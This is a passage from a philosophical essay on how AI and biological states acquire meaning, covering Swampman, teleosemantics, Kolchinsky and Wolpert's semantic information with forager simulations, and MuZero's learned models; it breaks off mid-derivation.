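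### The duplicate

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning struck a swamp and by chance produced an exact physical duplicate of him. This *Swampman* would go to Davidson's house and talk to his friends, who would not notice a difference. But no part of him would have evolved or learned to do anything.

A duplicate frog is a simpler example of the same point. It snaps at the same things as the original and has the same chance of surviving the winter. Any valuation in the original has an exact counterpart in the duplicate that tracks viability equally well. If tracking viability were enough for meaning, both frogs would have meaningful states or neither would. But according to theories that rely on evolutionary selection, only the original has them.

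Many people find it hard to believe that Swampman has no thoughts, and defenders of teleosemantics have tried to make this more plausible. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that assembles a replica of his old Toyota Tercel, in which the needle of the "gas gauge" never moves. Nobody made the "gauge" to measure anything, so the stuck needle isn't a malfunction. Millikan and Neander compare content to water. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but wasn't H₂O would not be water. In the same way, Swampman could appear to have thoughts without having any.

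The comparison is a fair answer to someone who relies on intuition alone, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why history matters. The chemical structure of water explains how water behaves now, whereas the frog's ancestry doesn't help predict its next snap once we know its present structure. Defenders can reply that biologists often classify things by history. A failed kidney still counts as a kidney, but it wouldn't if organs were classified by what they can do now.

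If a person's duplicate has a conscious sensation of red, it presumably seems to the duplicate that something is red, and this is already a state with content. Dretske avoided this result by making consciousness depend on content, so that Swampman would have neither. This is consistent, but it makes the original conclusion even harder to accept.

### Accounts based on the present

Mark Bickhard, a philosopher and psychologist, has long argued that a function that depends on the past can't affect what an organism does now. In his view, a part has a function if it helps keep the organism going, much as in the self-maintenance argument about bacteria. A state represents something by indicating what the organism could do next and how that would turn out. The frog's signal indicates that a flick of the tongue would lead to eating. That indication presupposes certain conditions, and if they don't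 hold, the flick fails and the frog can register the failure. The duplicate's signal would therefore have content from the first moment.

Bickhard's requirement that an organism be able to detect its own errors is attractive, but it makes it hard to explain why snapping at a pellet is an error. If the frog expects only to feel itself swallow something, the pellet meets that expectation and the frog is right. If the snap also presupposes nourishment, the frog is wrong but cannot find out at the time.

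Rosa Cao proposes a smaller departure from teleosemantics, in which a trait's function is what the trait is under selection pressure to do now, whatever it did in the animal's ancestors. Present facts about the environment determine that pressure, just as charges and currents determine an electromagnetic field. The duplicate frog's eyes would then have a function immediately, because frogs with worse eyes would leave fewer offspring in the same pond.

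In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) finds a middle way. Shea's account rests on *task functions*. An outcome is a task function of a system if it meets two conditions:

1. The system produces it robustly, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances.
2. Evolution or learning from feedback has stabilised it, or it has helped an individual organism to persist, or a designer intended it.

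The duplicate frog's signal has no content at first, but once snapping has kept the frog alive for a while, that history can give the signal content. Shea chooses among the signal's possible meanings by looking for the correlation that most directly explains success. That seems to favour food, because the signal's correlation with small dark moving things doesn't explain why frogs get fed unless those things are usually food.

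In a reply to critics, Shea defends counting such different processes together. He hypothesises that, at least in many central cases, task functions identify the successes that scientists explain by correct representation, and he argues that a cluster of features found in nature explains why. This defence is modest, but it lets us test the theory against explanations that psychologists already give, which we could not do with the duplicate alone.

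Shea's clause about persistence comes closest to the survival version of the tracking condition, but it applies only to organisms. A robot gets no function from the fact that docking keeps it running, though it can get one from having learned to dock or from a designer who intended it to dock. Shea therefore doesn't need Page's requirement that a system's standard rest on its own persistence.

### Training as selection

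In 1993 Dretske argued that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible because intelligence has to be learned and nothing artificial is learned. Neural networks are artificial, but their abilities are learned. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that their training can play the role that natural selection plays in teleosemantics. Training preserves combinations of weights, the adjustable numbers that determine a network's outputs, when they have the right effects and changes them when they don't. Unlike natural selection, it usually adjusts one network instead of letting some networks have more offspring than others. But Justin Garson has argued that selection doesn't require copying, and that keeping some features while losing others can be enough.

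There must be some limit on which processes can give things functions, because a leak in a gas hose may persist by poisoning anyone who comes to repair it, and nobody thinks the leak has a function. Butlin follows Shea in including learning among these processes because, like evolution, it builds complex systems that reliably bring about certain outcomes.

Butlin also distinguishes functions from goals. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned by comparing its label for each picture with the correct one. It has the function of classifying pictures, but its answer to one picture has no effect on the next. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, changes what it will see next with every move. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s, and adjusts that estimate in the direction of this error:

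R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the immediate reward, γ is a discount on later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next situation. Suppose a move brings no reward, the best next action has an estimated value of 10, γ is 0.9, and the current estimate for the move is 4. The error is 0 + 9 − 4 = 5, so the estimate goes up even though the program has received no reward. DQN learns to make moves because of what they lead to, and Butlin thinks this is what gives a system goals.

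On this account, DQN keeps its goals after its training stops. But suppose another network is trained, the way AlexNet was, to copy DQN's moves exactly. The account implies that this copycat has no goals, even though it gets the same scores. Butlin accepts this, along with the similar verdict that Swampman would not immediately be an agent. The argument for accepting it is that present reasoning alone wouldn't distinguish DQN from AlexNet, since neither does much reasoning before it responds. A critic could distinguish them by how their outputs affect their later inputs, but would then have to count the copycat as an agent.

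On Butlin's view, it matters exactly what each stage of training selects for, and this may differ between stages for the same system. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that the first stage of training a language model favours text that is merely probable, while fine-tuning selects against answers because they are false or incoherent.

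Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply Shea's reply about Swampman to such models and conclude that their lack of an evolutionary past need not prevent them from having content. But they warn against inferring content from correlations, because larger networks offer more chances for their activity to match some property by accident. Researchers therefore need to find out which later parts of the network use a state, and for what. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues more generally that, in teleosemantics, selection can settle what a state is about only if something is already organised to use it. If a robot computed its chance of survival perfectly but only wrote it to a log that nothing read, the result would play no role in what the robot did.

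### What a copy inherits

Exact duplicates are common in computing because anyone with a trained network's weights can copy the file, but such a copy is not a Swampman. *Learning and Selection Processes* describes things with functions as belonging to groups whose members resemble each other because of copying. Copied weights fit this description, so they inherit the original's functions before they have done anything. The machine equivalent of Swampman would be a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained network's weights exactly.

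Copies can also outlive their original purpose. Penguins' flippers descend from wings but are no longer for flying, so some philosophers tie function to recent selection. On their view, if engineers installed a warehouse robot's weights in a hospital robot, the weights would keep their old functions only until further training gave them new ones. If nobody trained them again, there would be no recent selection on which to base their functions. Peter Schwartz suggests that traits that have stopped varying keep their function while they remain useful, which would let an unchanged network keep its functions too.

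### Optimised to reflect

The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski adapted teleosemantics to ask when an AI system is honest. In *Teleosemantics!*, Demski (2023) argues that a symbol means whatever it has been optimised to reflect accurately. A map and a town carry equal information about each other, but the map is about the town, and not the reverse, because the mapmaker changes the map to fit the town. A liar's words are not optimised for accuracy, so Demski takes their meaning from the wider community of speakers, who correct each other's misuse of words.

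DQN's training adjusts its value estimates to fit the rewards that follow, so by Demski's test, which emphasizes accuracy, the estimates are about future reward. They would be about survival only if the reward depended on survival. This answer is clearer than the one for the frog, but it supports the relabelling objection, because the state that gets the content is an ordinary value function.

Later in 2023 Demski proposed a formal test for when one agent treats another's state as a belief about something. Suppose Bob has looked at a tossed coin and Alice hasn't. Alice treats Bob's state as a belief about the coin if she would adopt his probability on learning it:

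P(heads | Bob's probability of heads is p) = p

where P stands for Alice's probabilities. The test is precise, but it depends on Alice. Grounding was supposed to give a state its content without an outside interpreter.

Swampman raises the question of whether "optimised" describes a thing's past or its present form. Demski (2025), in *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, treats this largely as a choice. If the word describes the past, Swampman's thoughts mean nothing at first, though his brain would soon begin to improve them. If it describes the present form, they have meaning at once, but so does "1+1=2" when drifting gas particles spell it by accident. James Diacoumis, replying to Demski, suggests that a state should count as meaningful only if one mechanism produces it and another uses it, a condition that Swampman's thoughts meet and the gas does not. Diacoumis concedes that without a history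 it may be unclear which of several possible users determines what a state means.

Demski also traces a language model's purposes back through the training algorithm to the people who wrote it, and through them to evolution. Since human purposes also originate outside the individual, Demski doubts that the distinction between original and borrowed purposes is worth pursuing. Most teleosemanticists would object that natural selection has no purposes, whereas engineers do. A theory that explained all content by engineers' intentions would be circular, since intentions already have content. This is a serious problem for explaining how content first arose, but it doesn't show that a machine with borrowed purposes has no content.

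## The foraging agent with a noisy sensor

A simulated forager moves around a square world looking for food. It constantly uses up fuel, and a sensor registers the direction of any food nearby. If a programmer makes the sensor slightly less accurate, the forager lives almost as long as before, but it starves sooner if the sensor becomes much less accurate. According to a theory from statistical physics, the accuracy the forager needs to survive about as long shows how much of its information is meaningful to it.

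Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) set out the theory in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*. They sought a definition of meaningful information that applies to any physical system and depends only on how the system and its surroundings behave. They set teleosemantics aside because it depends on the past and covers only what natural selection has shaped. On their theory, if an exact duplicate of a frog suddenly came into existence, it would have the same meaningful information as the frog from the first moment. They also set aside theories that start from a goal assigned by a scientist, such as a trader's profit, because the information is then meaningful to the scientist and not to the system.

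### Scrambling the connection

Shannon's information theory measures how strongly two things are correlated, but not what the correlation means. Its standard measure, *mutual information*, is the number of bits by which learning the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. If food is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and an agent's memory always matches the food's location, the memory has 1 bit of mutual information with that location.

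Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this kind of correlation *syntactic information*. *Semantic information* is the part of it that a system needs in order to keep existing. To find out what the system needs, an analyst breaks the correlation and sees what happens:

1. Divide the world into a system and its environment, and choose a period of time.
2. Let both run from their actual starting conditions, and measure the system's viability at the end.
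3. Go back to the start and scramble the correlation, so that each state of the system and of the environment is as common as before but the two no longer match.
4. Let both run again under the same laws, and measure viability again.

The *viability value* of the information is the viability lost through scrambling. Some birds hide food and remember where they put it. If an experimenter moved these birds to random places, many more would die within a year, so their information has a high value. Rocks moved to other fields would crumble no faster, and hurricanes moved to equally warm seas would be in much the same condition an hour later, so their information has little or no value.

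This lets the theory distinguish a bacterium from a candle flame, which the enactivists found hard to do. Both can cease to exist, but a flame burns just as well when moved to another candle.

### Measuring existence

The comparison needs a number for how well the system is persisting. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy:

V = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x at the end of the period. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread across states. It is 0 if the system is certain to be in one state and 10 bits if it is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 states. Viability is the negative of entropy, so it is highest when the system's state is most predictable.

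One argument for using entropy to measure staying alive is that only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium. If its atoms could be in almost any arrangement, it is almost certainly dead. Suppose a system has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and is alive in 2¹⁰ of them. If its entropy is 82 bits, Kolchinsky and Wolpert's formula implies that its chance of being alive is at most about (100 − 82) / (100 − 10) = 0.2. Entropy also has well-understood links to heat and work, so Kolchinsky and Wolpert can compare the benefit of information with the minimum energy needed to acquire it.

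High entropy means that the system is probably dead, but low entropy doesn't mean that it is alive, because a system certain to be in one particular dead state has the highest possible viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge this, and add that a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy, so a system could turn from one into the other without losing viability.

They discuss several alternatives. One is the probability that the system is in a living state. This is closest to what most people mean by survival, but it requires a list of the living states, which nobody can produce for a real bacterium. Another is the system's distance from thermodynamic equilibrium, the state in which all net flows stop. That distance has no definite value for many systems that exchange energy with their surroundings, such as a layer of fluid heated from below.

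### One useful bit in 1,001

Scrambling everything shows that some of the information mattered, but not which part. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine an agent that knows which of two equally likely places contains food. It also has 1,000 bits of information about things that make no difference to its survival (say, the arrangement of pebbles on the ground). With all 1,001 bits scrambled, the agent would find the food only half the time. Scrambling only the 1,000 irrelevant bits would do it no harm.

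The theory therefore considers every way of scrambling part of the information. A *coarse-graining* φ sorts the possible states of the environment into groups, and the scrambled agent can no longer distinguish states within a group:

p̂(x | y) = p(x | φ(y))

In words, when the environment is in state y, the agent gets a state drawn at random from those it would have had across all the environment states in y's group. The *optimal intervention* is the coarse-graining that preserves the least mutual information while leaving viability unchanged. The mutual information it preserves is the *amount of semantic information*, 1 bit in this example.

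The *semantic content* of an agent's state is the probability of each environment state given the agent's state, after the optimal intervention. If the agent's memory corresponds to food on the left, its semantic content assigns probability 1 to "food on the left" and includes no specific information about pebbles.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulated an agent on a line of five places. It starts in the middle, at place 3, and knows exactly where the food is. It eats if it comes within one place of the food, and it starves after five steps without eating. The food is equally likely to be in any of the five places, so knowing its place gives the agent log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information. The starvation rates in the table follow from these rules if we ignore a small chance that the food decays.

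| Food locations that the agent can distinguish | Bits preserved | Starve by step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.32 | 0% |
| 1, {2, 3, 4}, 5 | 1.37 | 0% |
| {1, 5}, {2, 3, 4} | 0.97 | 20% |
| none | 0 | 24% |

The agent can already reach food at places 2, 3 and 4, so confusing them does no harm. The optimal intervention is the second row, and the agent has 1.37 bits of semantic information.

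### Compared with the tracking condition

A distinction can matter to survival in two ways, and the optimal coarse-graining involves a different one from the tracking condition. The two still resemble each other, because the coarse-graining keeps the distinctions that matter to survival and drops the rest.

By symmetry, the agent does equally well whether the food is at place 1 or place 5, so the tracking condition requires the two situations to have the same valuation. Yet if the agent couldn't distinguish them, it would go the wrong way half the time. A perfect valuation would give it at most the 0.97 bits in the third row. An agent with no other information would starve in one case out of five.

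The reverse can also happen. Suppose an agent on a small island knows whether a flood is coming but can do nothing about it. Its chance of survival is much lower if a flood is coming, so the tracking condition requires different valuations in the two cases. But scrambling the knowledge would not change the agent's chance of survival, so on Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory the knowledge is meaningless. This is surprising, since a person in that position would find the information very meaningful.

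The theory also doesn't require the agent to have a valuation. It applies to correlations between an agent's states and its surroundings, whether or not any quantity inside the agent rises as its situation improves. Only the viability function has to rank situations as better or worse, and the analyst computes it from outside the agent.

Information that harms the agent also counts as semantic information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert ran a second version of the five-place model in which the agent moves away from the food. This agent has the same 1.37 bits of semantic information, but the viability value of that information is −13.7 bits, compared with +22.1 for the agent that seeks food. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, constructed controllers with identical information profiles and opposite results, and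 proved that success at the controllers' task requires some information. So information can be necessary for doing well even though the amount an agent has doesn't show whether it is doing well or badly.

### Accurate information, badly used

Kolchinsky and Wolpert think information can misrepresent the world by having a negative viability value. Their own example counts against this, because the agent that avoids food has exact information about where the food is but uses it badly.

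The proposal also fails to count ordinary mistakes as mistakes. The frog that snapped at 960 insects and 40 seeds benefits from its signal overall, so the information has a positive value. If those figures are typical, the signal's content is roughly a 96 per cent chance of food and a 4 per cent chance of a seed. A seed is consistent with that content, just as a shower is consistent with a forecast of a 4 per cent chance of rain.

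The theory does contain a better tool. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define a *pointwise* measure for a single state of the agent, x, paired with a single state of the environment, y:

log₂ [ p̂(y | x) / p̂(y) ]

This measure is negative when the agent's state made the actual situation seem less likely than it usually is. If a bird's memory points to one tree and the food is under another, the measure is negative on that occasion, even if the bird's memory is usually reliable. A negative value would be a reasonable definition of being misled, though it still doesn't give the state a single condition for being true.

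The content may not be unique either. If an agent knows about two equally good sources of food but has time to reach only one, an analyst can scramble its knowledge of either one without making the agent do worse. Both interventions are optimal, so the same state of the agent is about the first source under one intervention and about the second under the other. Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat this as a sign of redundancy, which is sensible for measuring how much information an agent needs but less satisfactory for determining what the state is about.

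### The forager

The five-place model is small enough to test every coarse-graining. *Semantic Information in a Model of Resource Gathering Agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applied the theory to a forager, which is closer to an animal. The forager moves at constant speed across a square whose sides are 100 times the distance at which it can collect food. It senses food at up to four times that distance, turns towards it, and keeps going in that direction until it collects something. Each item refills a tenth of its tank. New food keeps appearing at random places, and old food decays.

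They took viability to be the forager's expected lifetime. To scramble its information, they added an error to the direction it takes when it senses food. A noise parameter η sets the largest possible error to η × 180 degrees either way, with every error in that range equally likely. With η = 0 the forager always aims correctly, and with η = 1 it sets off in a random direction. The information it gains from each detection is

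log₂ (1/η)

With η = ½, the error is at most 90 degrees and the forager gets 1 bit. Each halving of the noise adds another bit. These bits measure *transfer entropy*, the information a system acquires from its environment beyond what its own previous state predicts.

Sowinski and colleagues ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 200 noise levels, starting each forager with half a tank. Lifetime stayed nearly constant as they increased the noise, up to a threshold, and then fell steeply. They derived the threshold from geometry. A forager that aims at food on the edge of its sensing range will pass close enough to collect it if the error is small, and may miss if the error is large. With r as the collecting distance and R as the sensing distance, misses begin at

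η = (1/π) arcsin(r/R)

For r = 1 and R = 4, this gives η ≈ 0.08, a maximum error of about 14.5 degrees, or 3.64 bits per detection. That is slightly more precise than choosing the right hour on a clock face. The threshold was the same for foragers that searched in other ways, including random walks and occasional long straight journeys.

They also measured *viability per bit*, the additional lifetime gained from a little more information. It is low for a very noisy sensor, peaks near the threshold, and falls again once the forager is accurate enough. According to *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026), Maurizio Magarini described a related result in a talk on bacteria looking for food: they can survive as well as possible without maximizing mutual information, and their viability depends more closely on transfer entropy.

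The forager results are clear, but they don't exactly fit Kolchinsky and Wolpert's original definition. The plateau slopes slightly, because a forager with a small error travels a little farther to reach its food. With one bit more than the threshold, food at the edge of its range is in effect about 0.8 per cent farther away. The definition allows no loss of viability, so strictly it would require a perfect sensor, which provides infinitely many bits. The threshold of 3.64 bits therefore depends on treating a small loss as negligible.

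How much the sensor's information means also depends on the forager's surroundings. By Sowinski and colleagues' formula, a forager with a completely random sensor lives about 0.83 times as long as a full tank lasts, if it moves at the speed they used for their main results. If food appeared three times as fast, the same blind forager would live more or less indefinitely. A working sensor would then add almost nothing to a forager's survival, so its information would lose nearly all its meaning even though neither the forager nor the sensor had changed. Food plausibly matters less when there is plenty of it, but it is harder to believe that the sensor then no longer registers anything meaningful about food.

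### Whose standard is it?

Kolchinsky and Wolpert wrote in 2018 that the viability function is "exogenously determined by the scientist analyzing the system". In 2023, Sowinski, Kolchinsky and colleagues called viability "endogenously defined" and contrasted it with utility functions imposed from outside. In *The Physics of Life* (2025), Bartlett, Eckford, Kolchinsky and colleagues also deny that viability is an externally imposed utility function, and they cite the 2018 paper in support.

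The statements are compatible if they concern different things. Once somebody has chosen expected lifetime as the measure, the forager and its world determine how long the forager lives, and nobody has to score it for surviving. But Sowinski and colleagues chose lifetime from several possible measures and decided that an empty tank counts as death. They acknowledge that a system's existence can be defined in different ways.

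The valuation does have an endogenous part, but reward often has one too. When a designer chooses the number of parcels delivered as a robot's reward, the robot and the warehouse determine that number. The forager's threshold doesn't depend on survival in particular. It would still be 3.64 bits if the forager collected litter instead of food and its score were the amount it collected in an hour, because the threshold is the point at which the forager starts to miss its target.

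### Viability and utility

In 2018 Kolchinsky and Wolpert anticipated the objection that a viability function is no better than a utility function if a scientist chooses both, and they gave three reasons for rejecting it.

They require a viability function to be well defined for any physical system, whether a rock, a human or a galaxy, whereas utility functions usually apply to particular situations. Negative entropy comes close to meeting this requirement, but the expected lifetime used for the forager doesn't, because it depends on a definition of death for each system. Universality can also make a measure very useful to a physicist without making it the system's own standard. Every physical object has a mass, but nobody concludes that objects have a stake in keeping their mass.

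They also argue that an agent nearly always has to survive to achieve high utility over time, so viability captures a minimal component of almost every utility function. This is largely true, and it explains why information about survival is useful to agents with very different goals. But it makes survival valuable as a means to those goals. A salmon that dies after spawning and a robot built for a single dangerous job can both succeed without surviving long. If viability is a common component of utility functions, that also supports the objection that it is utility under another name.

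Their third reason is that it may be possible in principle to derive the viability function objectively, for example from a system's *attractors*, the states or cycles in which it tends to settle. This is the most promising of the three, because it would remove the scientist's choice. But life and death can both be attractors. McShaffrey and Beer could calculate which starting points let their model cell survive, but only after specifying what counted as its death. Bartlett and colleagues suggest defining viability as avoiding a "death-like" attractor, which leaves open what makes an attractor death-like.

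A physicist could answer that there are far more ways to be dead than alive, so death is a high-entropy state. This would give living systems an objective direction to avoid. But by the same standard, a crystal that keeps its shape for a million years would also count as very successful.

### Other functions in the same place

The mathematics works with any function that assigns a number to the system's final state. In *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025), Wolpert and Korbel use this mathematics to define the value of a computation. Their agent has a memory correlated with its environment. It processes the memory, uses the result to choose an action, and then interacts with the environment. The value of the computation depends on the agent's viability afterwards.

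Depending on the case, they take viability to be distance from equilibrium, the energy the agent saves when it returns to a target condition, or its gain in a resource such as carbon. They compare the arrangement to closed-loop control, in which a controller acts on measurements as a thermostat does, "just with unusual objective functions". An objective function is what a controller is supposed to maximise. This is a significant concession to the relabelling objection, since it comes from one of the theory's originators. However, it concerns the form of the theory and doesn't show that survival has no special role in life.

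*On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) defines semantic information as what a system needs to achieve its goal or maintain its existence. For a system that delivers drugs by sending molecules, it proposes to measure viability by channel capacity, the most information the system can transmit. Channel capacity is an engineering standard for good communication, and a system could meet it while breaking down.

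### Time, boundaries and starting conditions

The amount of semantic information also depends on how long the analyst waits. The agent on the line has information worth 22.1 bits of viability after five steps. After four steps, no agent has starved, with or without information. There is only one unit of food, so after a dozen steps nearly all of them are dead, including those with information about its location. The 22.1 figure also depends on the entropy of 100 bits that Kolchinsky and Wolpert assigned to death. With a smaller number, each starved agent would have lowered viability less.

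How much semantic information the agent has also depends on where food appears. If food appeared only at places 2, 3 and 4, the same agent would have log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information about it, none of it semantic. If food appeared only at the two ends, with equal probability, the agent would have 1 bit, all of it semantic. Similarly, Albantakis (2021) argues in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* that information measures computed from an agent's observed activity depend on the task environment, so they aren't intrinsic properties of the agent.

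Where the boundary between a system and its environment is drawn can determine which of them has the information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give the example of an artificial pancreas, which measures a person's blood glucose and delivers insulin. The environment has the life-saving information about the person if the device counts as part of the environment, but that information is internal if the device counts as part of the person. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) applies the theory on a much larger scale, to a model of a whole planet and its life. LuValle and colleagues treat the boundary as part of the observer's description, and suggest that a real individual might be one whose measurements change little when the observer redraws the boundary in other plausible ways.

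Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the boundary, period and starting conditions that give the most semantic information or the highest viability value. An analyst could then search a physical system for agents without deciding beforehand where they are. *What does it mean to be an agent?* also proposes ranking systems as agents by their semantic information. But Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave open which measure to maximise, and different measures could pick out different agents. For example, the agent that avoids food has as much semantic information as the one that seeks it, but a much lower viability value. The analyst also needs a viability function before starting the search.

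### Leaving viability out

In *Causal Leverage Density* (2024), Stuart Bartlett, who also worked on *The Physics of Life*, proposes keeping the scrambling but dropping viability. He argues that a neural network may contain meaningful information without any clear connection to its own survival. He adds that the Buddha's teachings changed the world but probably made little difference to how long the Buddha lived. Bartlett's measure compares a system's possible futures with and without some piece of information, then divides the difference by the number of bits scrambled. The analyst still has to choose the period and what to scramble.

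This removes the dispute about whose survival counts, and it would be easier to apply to machines. But it counts too many things as meaningful. If scrambling a loose bolt's position would decide whether a bridge collapses, that position has a lot of meaning on this measure, though it isn't about anything. The measure also doesn't distinguish better futures from worse ones, so it can't give an agent a goal.

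## The game-playing program that models only what affects its score

A chess program distinguishes better futures from worse ones because its designers score the result of every game. The program is in the same condition after a defeat as after a win, so these scores don't track its survival. The program is therefore a clear example of the task version of the tracking condition, in which two situations get different valuations exactly when their chances of success differ.

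The AI company DeepMind built the program MuZero to learn games without being given the rules. It learned chess, Go, the Japanese board game shogi and 57 Atari video games. Its internal model of a game has to predict only the score and what helps it choose moves. If relevance to success is enough for meaning, the contents of MuZero's model should be meaningful.

### A model that needn't contain the board

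Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, set out to combine planning with learning from experience. An earlier DeepMind program, AlphaZero, could plan far ahead in chess, but only because its designers supplied the rules. The best Atari programs learned from experience without building a model to plan with. MuZero learns a substitute for the rules, which has three parts:

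1. One part turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers, the *hidden state*.
2. Another takes a hidden state and a possible move, and produces the next hidden state and the immediate reward.
3. The last part takes a hidden state and estimates its value, along with a *policy*, which gives each move a probability according to how promising it looks.

To choose a move, MuZero strings these predictions together into imagined sequences of moves. It runs 800 simulations per turn in board games and 50 in Atari, and tends to play the moves that this search explored most. Training compares the predictions with what happened over the next few moves, and adjusts the network to reduce the total error:

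total error = error in reward + error in value + error in policy

In board games, the value should match the final result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). The policy should match the recommendation of the search, which looks further ahead than the network's first guess.

This total does not depend on whether the hidden state resembles the board. If the colour of the scenery in a video game never affects the score, MuZero's hidden state can omit it. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the hidden state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". That phrase describes how MuZero is trained, and the hidden states might still correspond closely to pieces and squares.

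The missing requirement did not visibly hurt performance. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and beat the previous best program in 42 of the 57 Atari games.

MuZero's valuations can be mistaken in an ordinary sense. If MuZero gives a type of position a value near 1 and then loses half of the games that reach it, the estimate is too high, and further training should lower it. The tracking condition, read literally, does not allow for such mistakes.

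### What a planner can safely ignore

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes in a model make no difference to planning. A planner repeatedly computes the same sum for each situation:

immediate reward + γ × expected value of the next situation

As before, γ discounts later rewards. Two models are *value equivalent* if this sum is the same under both for every way of acting and every value function in a chosen set.

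Suppose a robot leaving a corridor ends up in room A with probability 0.5, room B with probability 0.3 and room C with probability 0.2. Rooms A and B are worth 10 each and room C is worth nothing, so the expected value is 8. A model that gives A a probability of 0.8, B zero and C 0.2 also produces an expected value of 8. The model is wrong about where the robot will go, but this error will never make a planner that uses these values perform worse.

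If the robot is given another task, for which only room A is worth 10, the true expected value is 5 but the faulty model gives 8, so the two are no longer equivalent. In this example, only the true probabilities give the right answer for both tasks. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that adding ways of acting or value functions can shrink the set of acceptable models but never enlarge it, and that a model that is right for every way of acting and every value function must be perfect.

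Grimm and colleagues also compared value-equivalent models with models trained in the usual way to predict the next situation. The tests included a maze of four rooms, a game of catching a falling object, and balancing a pole on a cart. The value-equivalent models led to better behaviour, especially when the models were too small to capture everything. They count MuZero as applying the same principle. Of the five systems they compare, only MuZero's training covers both many ways of acting and many functions, and they suggest that this may explain its stronger performance.

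Older research covers which situations an agent can treat as the same. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorted the existing methods into five kinds. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of tasks like these.) The strictest kind merges situations only if they yield the same rewards and lead to the same places. Another merges two situations if every action has the same value in both, however the agent acts afterwards. The other three have weaker conditions for merging.

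In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman compared these three in a small grid world. The agent can move around, raise a number called "colour", or raise a counter. Neither increase is worth making, but the penalty for raising the colour grows as the colour rises, while the penalty for raising the counter stays the same.

| Situations merge if they share | What the agent still keeps track of |
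|---|---|
| the best achievable value of every action | column, row, colour |
| the best action and its value | column, row |
| the best action only | column |

The counter drops out immediately because it affects no action's value. Colour affects only the value of a pointless action, so an agent that needs to know only the best action can ignore it. An agent that plans with either of the first two rows still finds the best way to act. An agent that plans with the last row may not, because that row groups situations that have the same best action but different values.

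The tracking condition requires a valuation to merge situations merely because their values are equal, which none of the five kinds does. It also requires the values to be exactly equal, which may hardly ever happen. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) note that exact methods can't merge anything when no two situations are exactly alike, and study merging situations that are nearly alike instead. A usable tracking condition would need a similar tolerance, and somebody would have to choose its size.

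### Relevance as meaning

Thórisson and Talevi (2024), in *A Theory of Foundational Meaning Generation in Autonomous Systems, Natural and Artificial*, base their theory of meaning on relevance to goals. If a parrot squawks a violent threat, a listener understands the words but isn't frightened, because a parrot can't carry out the threat. Thórisson and Talevi call the meaning of the words *semantic*. Their theory is about *foundational* meaning, which is the significance of the event for the listener's own goals and plans.

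When new information arrives, the agent uses its knowledge of causes and effects to predict how its situation will develop. It then updates its goals in the light of these predictions, and makes plans:

information → predictions → goals → plans

The information's meaning to the agent is this whole structure, if the agent can trace it back to its top-level goals. For example, if someone points out a pedestrian to an agent driving a car, the agent may predict a collision. Avoiding harm is one of its goals, so the pedestrian means something to it. Even accurate information is meaningless to the agent if it makes no difference to any of the agent's goals.

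Thórisson and Talevi allow a designer to assign the agent's top-level drive, as with a vacuum cleaner whose purpose is to keep floors clean. Page, who requires a valuation to rest on the system's own persistence, would presumably reject this. Thórisson and Talevi instead require the agent to be autonomous, meaning that it can act on its own knowledge without asking a designer or teacher what to do. On their account, meaning depends only on what the agent knows now, not on its history, so a duplicate of the agent that suddenly came into existence would have the same meanings from the start.

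MuZero does some of what this theory describes. It predicts, plans towards a goal, and gets no help during a game. But Thórisson and Talevi also require knowledge that the agent can inspect and reason about, including knowledge of how reliable its own models are, and they restrict the theory to agents in the physical world. MuZero can't inspect its hidden states, which are lists of numbers. It therefore has no foundational meaning in their strict sense, although its model contains a lot of information relevant to its goal.

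The theory sensibly explains why a pedestrian matters to a driver, but it explains grounding less well. Thórisson and Talevi call an agent's knowledge grounded if an unbroken chain of sufficiently reliable causal models connects its perceptions to its top-level goals. But the agent must first classify what it sees as a pedestrian, and they say it does so with knowledge it already has. Harnad asked what makes such knowledge be about pedestrians at all. If the answer is that plans based on it tend to succeed, the theory becomes a form of success semantics and faces the difficulties Nanay found in that view.

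### Deriving the relabelling objection

An engineer might say that reinforcement learning already includes relevance to a goal, under the name "expected reward". Something close to this follows from the tracking condition. As before, W(s) is the chance of success in situation s, and V(s) is the agent's valuation of it.

1. Suppose that V meets the tracking condition. Situations with the same W have the same V, so W(s) alone determines V(s), and V(s) = f(W(s)) for some function f. Situations with different W have different V, so f is one-to-one.
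2. Suppose also that a higher chance of success always gets a higher valuation. Then f is increasing.
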